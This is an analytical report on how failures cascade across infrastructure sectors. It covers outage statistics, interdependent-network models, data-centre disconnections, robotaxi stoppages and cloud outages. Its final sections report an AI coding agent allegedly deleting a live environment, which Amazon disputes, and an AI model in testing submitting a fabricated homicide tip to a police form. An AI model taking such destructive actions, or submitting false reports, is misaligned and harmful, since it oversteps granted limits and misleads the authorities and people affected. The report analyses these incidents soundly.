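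Precautions against a failure in one sector can also disrupt others. During the British floods of 2007, officials feared that the dam at Ulley Reservoir would collapse, so they turned off many essential services in the area below it. A false alarm from an AI system monitoring a dam could have the same result.

The Iberian blackout is more recent, and researchers can study it with better instruments. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) reports that it left 60 million people without power for 24 hours. Citing the power engineer Bialek, the paper calls it the first major blackout caused by excessive voltage. Bialek attributes the escalation partly to overvoltage protection that was set too low and disconnected equipment unnecessarily. Thapa and colleagues listed defences that worsen a failure among the mechanisms AI might introduce, but ordinary protective equipment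 with badly chosen settings can also worsen one.

The voltage and frequency disturbances both occurred within the energy sector. The abnormal voltages stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance reached the whole continental European grid, according to *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026).

The best figures on a failure crossing sectors are for Internet traffic. *SPARC* (2026) reports that data centres in Spain and Portugal kept running on backup power, but traffic at four major Iberian exchange points, where networks hand data to one another, fell by 33% to 70%. Part of that fall was probably lost demand rather than a telecoms failure, because a household without power for its router sends no data even when the exchange is working. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola that depended on Iberian connections.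 The disruption in Angola is the stronger evidence that the failure crossed into telecoms, because homes and offices there do not draw their power from the Spanish grid.

Even with these measurements, *SPARC* describes the dependence between the grid and the Internet as still unmeasured, because the data are in separate places and separate groups of researchers study them. The older accounts of stopped traffic signals and dead cash machines show that failures spread to transport and payments, but not how often.

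Newer attempts to compile lists have had similar problems. JRC's *Cross-border impacts on Networks due to natural hazards* (2023), a study for the European Commission, set out to list major incidents in which a natural hazard disrupted networks in more than one country, and found this harder than expected because official and reliable sources were scarce. The incident dashboard of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts an incident under every sector it affected, so it shows that several sectors were affected but not whether a failure in one caused the failures in the others.

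### How one outage leads to the next inside the grid

Utilities record transmission line outages whether or not the press reports them. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) uses 14 years of records from one North American utility, starting in January 1999. The analysis covers the 10,942 automatic outages and excludes planned ones.

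The records give the minute at which each outage began but not its cause, so the team inferred the chains from timing. The team counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it began an hour or more after the previous one, because operators usually finish corrective actions within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, because protective equipment usually finishes acting within a minute. In an example based on a real cascade, one line fails at 15:22, one at 15:25, one at 15:27, two at 15:37, one at 15:49 and one at 15:57, which makes seven outages in six generations. By this definition, the whole record contained 6,687 cascades, and 84% of them stopped after the first generation.

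Dobson had earlier applied a branching process to data of this kind. A branching process is a mathematical model of a family tree in which each individual has a random number of children, those children have children in turn, and the family grows or dies out. Here each failure is a parent and the failures it causes are its children. The propagation rate is the average number of failures that one failure directly causes.

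Suppose a utility recorded 100 failures in the first generation, 20 in the second, 5 in the third and 1 in the fourth. Any of these 126 failures could have caused others, and 26 came after the first generation, so the estimated propagation rate, λ, is 26/126, or about 0.21. Each initial failure led to an average of 126/100 = 1.26 failures, counting itself. The formula 1/(1 − λ) gives the same number, but it holds only while λ is below 1. As λ approaches 1, the average total grows without limit, and in a real grid the cascade would stop only when no equipment was left to fail or somebody intervened.

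The average is a poor guide to the worst case. Two grids could each have 1,000 initial failures. In the first, 260 of those failures cause one more each, and these cause no others. In the second, 999 cause nothing and the last one brings down 260 other lines. Both grids have 1,260 failures, a propagation rate of 0.21 and a mean of 1.26 failures per initial failure. Yet the second would have a severe outage, while customers of the first might never notice a problem.

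Real outages partly resemble the second grid. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) used the same records and found that a cascade becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. The probability that a cascade has exactly *k* generations is proportional to 1/*k*^*s*, a pattern known as a Zipf distribution, with *s* close to 3. This fit implies that a first generation leads to a second about 17% of the time, a second to a third about 38%, and a third to a fourth about 52%. One would expect this increase if each failure weakens the grid.

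The rising probabilities make long cascades far more common than they would be at a constant rate. If every generation had a one-in-six chance of producing another, about one cascade in ten million would reach ten generations. Under Dobson's fit, about one in 200 would.

Long cascades are more common during storms, when *s* falls to 2.2 and 3.7% of cascades reach ten or more generations, compared with 0.4% at other times. For any *s* of 3 or less, the fitted distribution has infinite variance, so one extreme event can shift the average even after years of data. Customers of a storm-prone utility would therefore learn little of what they need to know from its mean propagation rate alone.

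The storm figures probably overstate how much one failure causes another, because the method relies on timing alone. If a moving storm knocks down one line at 15:00 and another at 15:20, the method counts them as two generations, even if the first failure had nothing to do with the second. The distances between failures suggest this may be happening. Among successive generations, 23% were the same line failing again, 17% were a neighbouring line and 60% were farther away. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. Steps that long do occur in genuine cascades, because power that can no longer use one line may overload another far away, but weather can also cause separate failures that far apart.

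Line records also cover only one sector. They can show that a line failed at 15:37 but not that a pumping station downstream lost pressure an hour later. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies a version of the method with several types of failure, each of which can cause the others, so the method could cover more than one sector. With two sectors, power and water, an analyst would need four rates: power to power, power to water, water to power and water to water. The analyst could estimate the first from a power company's logs and the last from a water company's, but would have to match the two sets of logs event by event to estimate the other two. Treating failures of AI systems as a third type would raise the number of rates to nine, and the older logs contain no data for estimating the new ones.

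It is also unclear whether cascades between sectors have the same heavy tail as cascades inside the grid. Dobson suggests that the pattern may hold for other infrastructures and calls this testable. Bloomfield and colleagues fitted a model to the British news data and got a nearly exponential curve instead, in which each additional infrastructure makes an event rarer by a roughly constant factor. The two curves can be close for small events but differ greatly for large ones. If 15% of incidents reach a second sector and each later step is also 15% likely, about one incident in 1,900 reaches five sectors. Under a Zipf distribution, which has a heavy tail, the same 15% at the first step gives about one in 60.

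In 125 incidents, the exponential curve predicts no five-sector event and the Zipf curve predicts two, which is too small a difference to decide between them. Dobson calculated that estimating the frequency of large cascades to within a factor of 1.5 requires about 1,000 cascades, including those that never spread. The utility in the study had 478 a year, so collecting 1,000 would take about two years. (Dobson's paper gives 1.3 years, apparently from dividing the number of outages, not cascades, by 14.) Collecting 1,000 incidents from British news reports, at about 21 a year, would take nearly 50 years.

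## What mathematical models predict, and how far they have been checked

Where there are too few records of real cascades, researchers can simulate many more with a mathematical model, but the simulations are only as realistic as the model's assumptions. The best-known model predicts that two interdependent networks can collapse suddenly after damage that either would survive alone. Engineers have compared some models with real blackouts, but those comparisons cover only the power grid, not the sectors that depend on it.

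### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) introduced the model. Its example is a network of power stations and a network of the computers that control them. The two networks have the same number of nodes, and the links within each are random. Each power station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

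A cascade runs as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The power network breaks into fragments. Stations outside the largest fragment stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network, now missing those computers, breaks into fragments too. Computers outside its largest fragment stop working, and so do their stations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a round causes no new failures.

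The outcome depends on *p*, the share of nodes that survive the first failure, and *k*, the average number of links per node. In very large random networks, the pair of networks collapses completely if *p* is below about 2.4554/*k*, while a single network holds together until *p* falls to 1/*k*. With an average of four links per node, the pair collapses once fewer than about 61% of nodes survive, whereas a single network holds together until only 25% survive.

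The reason lies in a short equation. Let *S* be the share of nodes still working at the end. A node has at least one link to the working cluster with probability 1 − e^(−*kS*), so for a single network *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)). In the pair, a node and its partner both need such a link, which squares the bracket: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))². Solving both equations for *k* = 4 gives these results:

| Survive the first failure | Working at the end, one network | Working at the end, two interdependent networks |
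|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

When *S* is small, the bracket is roughly *kS*. In a single network, halving *S* then halves both sides of the equation, so the working cluster can shrink smoothly to nothing. In the pair, halving *S* halves the left side but cuts the right side to a quarter, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. The smallest sustainable cluster is 1.2564/*k*, or about 31% of the nodes when *k* is 4, and slightly more initial damage reduces it to zero.

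A cascade can appear to be dying out before it causes total collapse. If 61% of nodes survive the first failure, the next four rounds leave 54%, 45%, 41% and 39% working. The losses per round keep shrinking as the working share nears 31%, then grow until no nodes work.

The threshold is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. The grid that Dobson and colleagues reconstructed from one utility's outage records had 361 nodes, and at that size chance alone would blur the threshold by two or three percentage points. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with very many links, help less in a pair of interdependent networks than in a single network. Hubs normally hold a network together when nodes fail at random, but in the pair a hub may depend on a partner with a single link, and it fails when that partner is cut off.

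Computer simulations of random networks agreed closely with these formulas, which confirms the mathematics but not that infrastructure behaves this way. Physicists have since built a material that does behave this way, described in the review *Multilayer network science* (2025). It has two layers of superconductor separated by an insulator. When a grain in one layer stops superconducting, it gives off heat that can make grains in the other layer stop too. The material is limited as evidence about infrastructure because it has no equivalent of operators, backup generators or water towers.

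### Objections and replies

The sudden collapse requires failures to travel back and forth. If the computers needed the power stations but the power stations didn't need the computers, the cascade would end after one pass. The usual real example of a loop is the 2003 Italian blackout. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) reports that a damaged power station led to failures in Internet networks, which caused further failures in both systems. But the TNO news database contained hardly any such loops, either because they are uncommon or because journalists rarely notice them.

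Critics also object that few real dependencies are total. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), the modellers' follow-up under the same title, responds by covering partially dependent networks as well. A simple version, in which the first failure strikes a node and its partner together, shows how much partial dependence matters. If only a fraction *q* of nodes need their partners, the equation becomes *S* = *pg*(1 − *q* + *qg*), where *g* is the bracket 1 − e^(−*kS*).

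With four links per node and half the nodes dependent, the threshold falls from 61% to 46%, and the smallest sustainable cluster from 31% to about 12%. If fewer than a third are dependent, the networks decline gradually, without a jump. *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks* (2026) cites a paper co-written by Shlomo Havlin, an author of the original model, which reports that weaker coupling makes the abrupt transition continuous. It also cites a paper reporting that interdependence does not always sharpen the transition.

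Backup power and stored water are harder to represent because the model runs in rounds instead of hours. A hospital with three days of diesel fails in the same round as one with none. Later versions partly relax this rule. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) gives nodes several suppliers and a threshold for staying in service. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) uses a model of power and communications in which equipment can run at reduced capacity as well as fail. But a full water tower helps because repair crews may restore power before it empties, and only a model that tracks time can represent that.

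### Following the electricity

The most serious objection to connectivity models is that they leave out how electricity flows. They treat a substation as working if it has a path to the rest of the grid. In a real grid, electricity divides among all available paths according to their resistance to flow, and when one line fails, the power it carried may overload a line far away. Dobson and colleagues found that successive failures among the first 18 line outages of the western North American blackout of August 1996 were between two and six nodes apart, with a mean of 3.2, so none was on a line next to the previous one.

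In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared measures of connectivity with a model of power flow. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and from one standard test grid. The flow model works out how much power each line carries, disconnects lines that stay badly overloaded, and recalculates until no more fail. If the grid splits, the model adjusts generation and then cuts off customers until supply and demand match.

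In the flow model, removing ten random nodes blacked out an average of 20% of demand, compared with 72% for the ten busiest nodes and only 5% for the ten least busy. An earlier connectivity study had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage, and its findings had reached the press and the government. The flow model's results did not support that conclusion, although the two studies measured load differently.

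Connectivity was also a poor guide to individual blackouts. Across all the simulations, blackout size had a correlation of 0.48 with connectivity loss, the share of generators that nodes could no longer reach. For random failures, the kind Buldyrev and colleagues studied, the correlation was only 0.21. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues did not test the two-network model, and their flow model is a simplification. But their results cast doubt on forecasts that ignore how power flows through a real grid.

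The flow model is more realistic but needs more data. It requires the generation and demand at every node, and the electrical properties and safe limit of every line. Hines and colleagues had to request the eastern grid data under federal rules for sensitive infrastructure information. Adding water to the model would also require pump loads, pipe capacities and tank levels, which would come from different companies.

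Economic models avoid this problem by working with whole sectors. The inoperability input-output model, which the systems engineer Yacov Haimes and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, estimates how far each sector falls short of normal output. Suppose a storm cuts power output by 10%, each 1% loss of power cuts water output by 0.5%, and each 1% loss of water cuts power output by 0.1%. In total, power output then falls by about 10.5% and water output by about 5.3%. Doubling the initial loss doubles both totals, so this model never produces a sudden collapse.

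Data for input-output models are easier to find, because statistics offices publish tables of what each industry buys from the others. But spending can be a poor measure of dependence. Electricity may be a small part of a water company's costs, even though the company's pumps cannot run without it.

### Checks against real blackouts

Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and other members of a working group of the engineering association IEEE reviewed how well such tools perform in *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016). They distinguish verification, which checks that software solves its own equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the answers are right. They do not expect a model to reproduce the exact sequence of line failures in a blackout, because a power line that barely stays in service one day may fail the next under almost the same conditions,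 and the rest of the cascade can then differ.

A team of engineers led by Dmitry Kosterev simulated the August 1996 blackout, which interrupted 30,390 megawatts of demand and affected 7.5 million customers. The simulation matched the recorded measurements only after the team made substantial changes to the models of individual components. The team found errors in those models this way, but the match was weaker evidence that the corrected simulation could predict another blackout, because the team had used the recordings to correct it.

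A less demanding test compares the statistics of many simulated cascades with those of many real ones. Researchers ran a simulator called OPA on a 1,553-node model of the western grid and compared its blackout sizes and the spread of its line outages with historical records. Bialek and colleagues report reasonable agreement. The researchers had also used western data to set the simulator's parameters, so the test was only partly independent.

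Researchers can also compare models with one another. On the Italian grid, a fast simulator called PRACTICE and a much more detailed one produced similar sequences of failures early in a cascade but not later. *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021) compares several simulators on one test grid and finds that they give similar probabilities for small blackouts but disagree more about medium and large ones. The models are therefore least reliable for larger blackouts, which are the most likely to disrupt other sectors.

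The working group concluded that the available tools showed "no consistency in results" and that engineers did not yet know which mechanisms a model must include. A lack of data has limited progress since then. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) notes that complete records of blackouts are rare, partly because of confidentiality, and that it remains unclear whether tuning a simulator to one blackout improves its forecasts of others.

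Bialek and colleagues single out human operators as particularly hard to model. Operators' poor awareness of the state of the grid contributed to major disturbances in 2003, 2006 and 2011, while their good decisions can stop a cascade. Most AI in the grid advises people, so a model without operators leaves out the step at which that advice would take effect.

Models of cascades within the power grid can be checked statistically because North America has about 13 very large blackouts a year. There is much less data for checking cross-sector models, because the recorded cascades between sectors are few and mostly shallow.

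### Models with an AI layer

Most models from 2025 and 2026 that include AI treat it as a source of electricity demand. Under the strict definition adopted earlier, a failure caused only by that demand does not count as AI-mediated. These models are still useful because they show how data centres and the grid can disturb each other, and because they have begun to be tested against real events.

*Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (Lu, Xiao and Weng, 2026) simulated ten data centres on a standard 39-node test grid. Data centres protect their equipment by switching to batteries or generators when the grid voltage drops too far. In one run, a fault caused a data centre to disconnect. When it reconnected, its returning demand lowered the voltage again, and a second, more sensitive data centre disconnected.

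The team had measurements of computing loads from three research facilities and published profiles of cooling demand. It chose the sites and fault locations at random and drew the protection settings from plausible ranges. Those settings determine whether the second data centre disconnects, but disconnections are too rare in routine data for anyone to estimate the settings reliably. The team also compared its model with another simulation, which it calls a real-world reference and which replayed the measured loads under the same protection settings. The two agreed well, but the comparison tested the load model, not the chain of disconnections.

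A real event later provided a partial check, when a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia out of service on 22 July 2026. According to *When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear* (2026), the grid's protection cleared the fault correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The resulting voltage disturbance caused a second drop in demand of 1,099 megawatts. (The paper gives a total of about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two.) The event confirms that one group of data centres can trigger disconnections at others, but it does not confirm the mechanism in the simulation, because the second wave followed the loss of demand rather than its return.

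Grid measurements alone may not be enough to test such models. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a meter at the grid connection sometimes cannot distinguish a data centre that has disconnected from one that is doing less computing. If demand falls by a fifth, a fifth of the equipment may have switched to batteries, or everything may still be connected but a training job has paused. The two can look different in the first moments of a disturbance, if the recorder is fast enough. Otherwise investigators need the facility's computing records, which operators do not yet have to share.

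*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) reports that a library of data-centre models from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has not yet been validated against measured data. Events that could be used for this validation are accumulating, and *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists several, including one in Dallas in May 2024 in which a data centre failed to return to grid power after a generator fault and ran on batteries until they were empty.

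Other studies examine when and where data centres use power. Du, Ardiles-Cruze and Mohammadi (2026), in *Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers*, simulated equipment failures on a 30-node test grid. Concentrating data-centre demand in the same hours, without increasing the total, raised unmet electricity demand by 34.4%. The team assumed the demand pattern rather than measuring it. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) models operators that move computing work to wherever electricity is cheapest, and finds that this can worsen congestion in parts of the grid. Its main cases assume that moving or interrupting work costs nothing, so the paper describes the resulting shifts in demand as an upper bound.

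Very few models include decisions made by AI. In the smart-grid scenario in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), many AI agents respond to prices, but their behaviour is assumed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) instead observed real language models. Four of them acted as small electricity producers that shared one energy reserve, with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. By protecting their own supply, they could draw the reserve below a sustainable level, which left less for all of them later. However, the energy system was simulated, and the failure stayed within one sector.

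None of these models covers the path that worries Thapa and colleagues, in which operators in several sectors rely on the same AI model. The two-network model gives a rough idea of why sharing could matter. When nodes have four links on average, a collapse requires the networks to lose 39% of their nodes at once. Suppose the control software at each of 361 pairs of nodes has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the networks will practically never lose that many nodes at once. If 40% of the pairs use one AI model with the same 1% chance of failing, the networks will lose that many on about one day in a hundred.

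Both networks would then probably collapse if every node depended on its partner, but about 47% of the nodes would keep working if only half did. Operators with a working fallback might lose no nodes, so a forecast for real infrastructure would need data on fallbacks and dependencies as well as on how many operators share a model.

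## Incidents in which an automated or AI system stood between sectors

Several recent incidents involved a driverless taxi, a cloud provider's automation or an AI agent near the boundary between two sectors. In the best-documented one, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left driverless taxis stopped in the road, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most of the others either involved no AI or stayed within one sector.

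### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, including many on routes used by Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

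To illustrate how quickly such a backlog can grow, suppose the remote team can answer 600 requests an hour. At 500 requests an hour, few cars would wait long. At 700, the backlog would grow by 100 an hour, and after two hours a newly stopped car would wait 20 minutes. Nobody outside Waymo can repeat this calculation with real figures. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

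The number of stops is public, partly because California had defined what counts as one before the power cut. A "stoppage event" lasts at least two minutes and involves a car that cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo told the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that its fleet logged 1,593 of these in the affected area, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The fleet there numbered 829 cars, so the average was almost two stops per car. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. (SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which appears to confuse stops with cars.)

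*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency management departments, is the fullest outside account. It lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked city transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

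The filing also identifies three cases in which Waymos hindered the fire department. In one, a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near 7th and Natoma Streets. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, when Waymo suspended its service. In another, a Waymo blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

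The third car was in the way at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more units. It does not seem to have delayed the first firefighters, who arrived at 2:20 p.m., two minutes after dispatchers sent them. The filing does not explain why the car had stopped. If the power failure stopped it, the failure hindered the response to its own cause, but the car may have stopped because of the fire.

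The San Francisco event passes the involvement test, because Waymo itself attributes some of the congestion to delays in answering its cars. The city would have had gridlock even without the cars, and SFMTA concedes that their effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The case that the cars made a difference is much stronger for the ambulance, since a human driver would probably have moved out of its way. A comparison with the fallback is less useful here, because the cars were already relying on their fallback, the remote staff, who could not keep up.

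This case passes the spread test only if the power cut caused the car to stop, but driverless cars also obstruct emergency vehicles on ordinary days. If six incidents are normal for a Saturday, the power cut accounts for about 36 of the 42 incidents, or 86%. This estimate is crude because the baseline is a single day and the city believes its staff left many incidents unrecorded during the emergency. It suggests that the power cut probably stopped the car that blocked the ambulance, but does not prove this.

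The two crossings differ on the route test. The failure reached the roads mainly through ordinary traffic signals, which held up human drivers too. It then reached health care through a driverless car that stood in an ambulance's way. If the power cut was what stopped that car, the crossing into health care ran through an AI system.

Telecoms failures may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled mobile networks as well as traffic signals. In an email quoted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson blamed delayed confirmations on the scale of the power cut and "its impact on local connectivity". In its later account, Waymo mentions only the surge in requests. Both explanations may be true, but the remedies differ, because hiring more remote staff would not help a car that cannot reach them.

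Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, so clearing a street might require moving them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. This may be difficult with a remote assistance system that treats each car separately. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Its record in December 2025 is therefore only a partial guide to how the current system would perform.

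### Other robotaxi failures

A larger simultaneous failure happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). They said nobody was hurt, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars being hit from behind.

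The failure of an AI-driven fleet was a step in this event, and a hundred human taxi drivers would not all have stopped at the same time. But "system failure" could refer to the driving software, a central server or a lost data connection. The failure crossed from communications into transport if a telecoms fault stopped the cars, but stayed within transport if Baidu's own software did. The published accounts do not establish the cause, and they report no failure in any third sector. In response, China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

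Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymos in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, a storm flooded streets that the cars could not navigate, and Waymo paused its service because of the resulting traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Both failures were within the transport sector, but they show that conditions other than a power cut can also immobilise many of these cars at once, and an ambulance could encounter a stopped car in any of them.

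### Data centres that left the Virginia grid

If many data centres switch to backup power at the same time, the grid suddenly has more electricity than customers are using. This happened in Virginia on 10 July 2024, when a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line.

Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to switch it back on, as it usually does, because many faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so every attempt caused another fault. NERC's *Incident Review* reports six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the local voltage fell to 25–40% of normal.

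Many data centres would have returned to grid power within moments, but some had a control that counted voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, this control moves the data centre to its backup supply, where it stays until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that point and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts.

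The loss depended heavily on the line's reconnection settings. The six dips came in three pairs, the second 16 seconds after the first and the third a minute after the second. If the first two pairs had also been a little over a minute apart, no data centre with the typical setting would have counted three dips in a minute. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's automatic reconnection and the data centres' counting. Both controls worked as intended, but together they disconnected as much demand as a large city has.

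The controls that made these decisions were timers and counters, not AI systems. Some of the computers may have been running AI models, but the strict definition excludes AI that matters only as a source of demand. The event also fails the spread test, because the data centres moved to backup power and the grid coped easily. Its frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and settled in about four minutes, although operators had to lower the voltage.

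The event of 22 July 2026, described earlier as a partial check on a simulation, was about two and a half times as large. Total demand on the regional grid, which PJM operates, fell nearly 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. PJM calls this the largest such event it has experienced, and lists another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025.

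The 2024 loss was mainly a common-mode event, because most of the demand disconnected at once after many data centres had counted the same three dips. The 2026 loss was a small cascade in which the first disconnections triggered others, although PJM reports no significant effect on the grid's reliability.

Either event could have become a cross-sector cascade if the backup power supplies had failed, as they did at the Rome telecoms centre in 2004. Hospitals and banks might then have lost the software they ran in those buildings. Investigators would have needed records from both the grid and the data centres to trace the cause. Power Magazine points out that a data centre's own event log does not show the grid's difficulties as a problem.

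### One supplier with customers in many sectors

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's products use machine learning to detect attacks, but the crashes came from an error in how the software read a file of detection rules, not from an AI model's output.

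Hospitals, airlines and many other sectors failed on the same day mainly because they had installed the same file. The event was therefore mostly a common-mode failure rather than a cascade, in which one sector's failure causes another's. A clinic whose own computers worked, for example, might have been unable to get test results because a laboratory's computers had crashed. Such knock-on failures probably occurred, but a count of crashed machines would not show them.

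Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the directory entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software looks up this entry to find out where to send requests to DynamoDB. One AWS program writes plans for what the entry should contain, and three copies of a second program carry out those plans.

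That night one of the three copies was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, but before it could install that plan, a second copy installed a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now live, and left the directory entry empty. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers had to.

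Engineers restored the entry after just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about twelve hours more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect. There were so many servers that attempts timed out, and the system queued further attempts. Engineers cleared the queue by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system. As with the backlog in San Francisco, a recovery process that worked for small failures could not handle a large one.

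An ordinary automatic safety check then made the failure worse, as overvoltage protection had in the Iberian blackout. The check tested new servers before their network connections were ready, marked healthy equipment as failed, and took it out of service.

AWS's account describes ordinary software and does not mention AI, so the outage fails the involvement test. It might pass under the broad definition of AI that New York's utility regulator adopted, which arguably covers a program that decides how to distribute traffic among servers. But if such programs count as AI, then AI would have been involved in a large share of all computer failures, and the category would be of little use.

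The outage probably crossed sectors. Amazon sells a call-centre service called Connect, and people who phoned organisations using Connect heard busy tones, error messages or silence. If one of those organisations was a bank or a clinic, a failure in cloud computing caused one in finance or health care. AWS does not name the affected customers, so proving this would require a customer's own records, including records showing whether it had another way to take calls.

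### AI agents with access to live systems

A much smaller AWS disruption in December 2025 attracted attention because an AI agent may have caused it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". According to one account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such reports, the outage lasted 13 hours. The Decoder reported that a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that this was one of at least two such outages.

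Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error in configuring access controls and says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. It says the disruption affected one tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. CRN reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

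The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. An agent needs permission to delete an environment, and excessive permissions do no damage until someone or something uses them. Under Wright's test, described earlier, both the agent's action and its permissions would be causes. It is unclear whether an engineer with the same permissions would also have deleted the environment. A competent engineer might have chosen a less drastic repair, in which case the agent made a difference. But if the deletion was a standard repair that went wrong because of the permissions, the agent may not have made a difference. The agent's command log and the instructions it received would help answer this, but neither is public.

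Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. This safeguard would protect against a careless engineer as well as an AI agent, so it does not show which account is right. Even if the press account is right, the outage is not evidence of a failure spreading between sectors. Customers temporarily lost a tool for viewing costs, and neither side reports a failure in another sector.

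A better-documented near miss in July 2026 shows how long an AI system's action can go unnoticed. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. On 18 July the model submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

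The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October, which was 81 days after the submission.

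The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several kinds of unintended action and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this case, since no investigator acted on the tip. But this was because a spam filter on the receiving website caught it, not because anyone knew that an AI system had written it.

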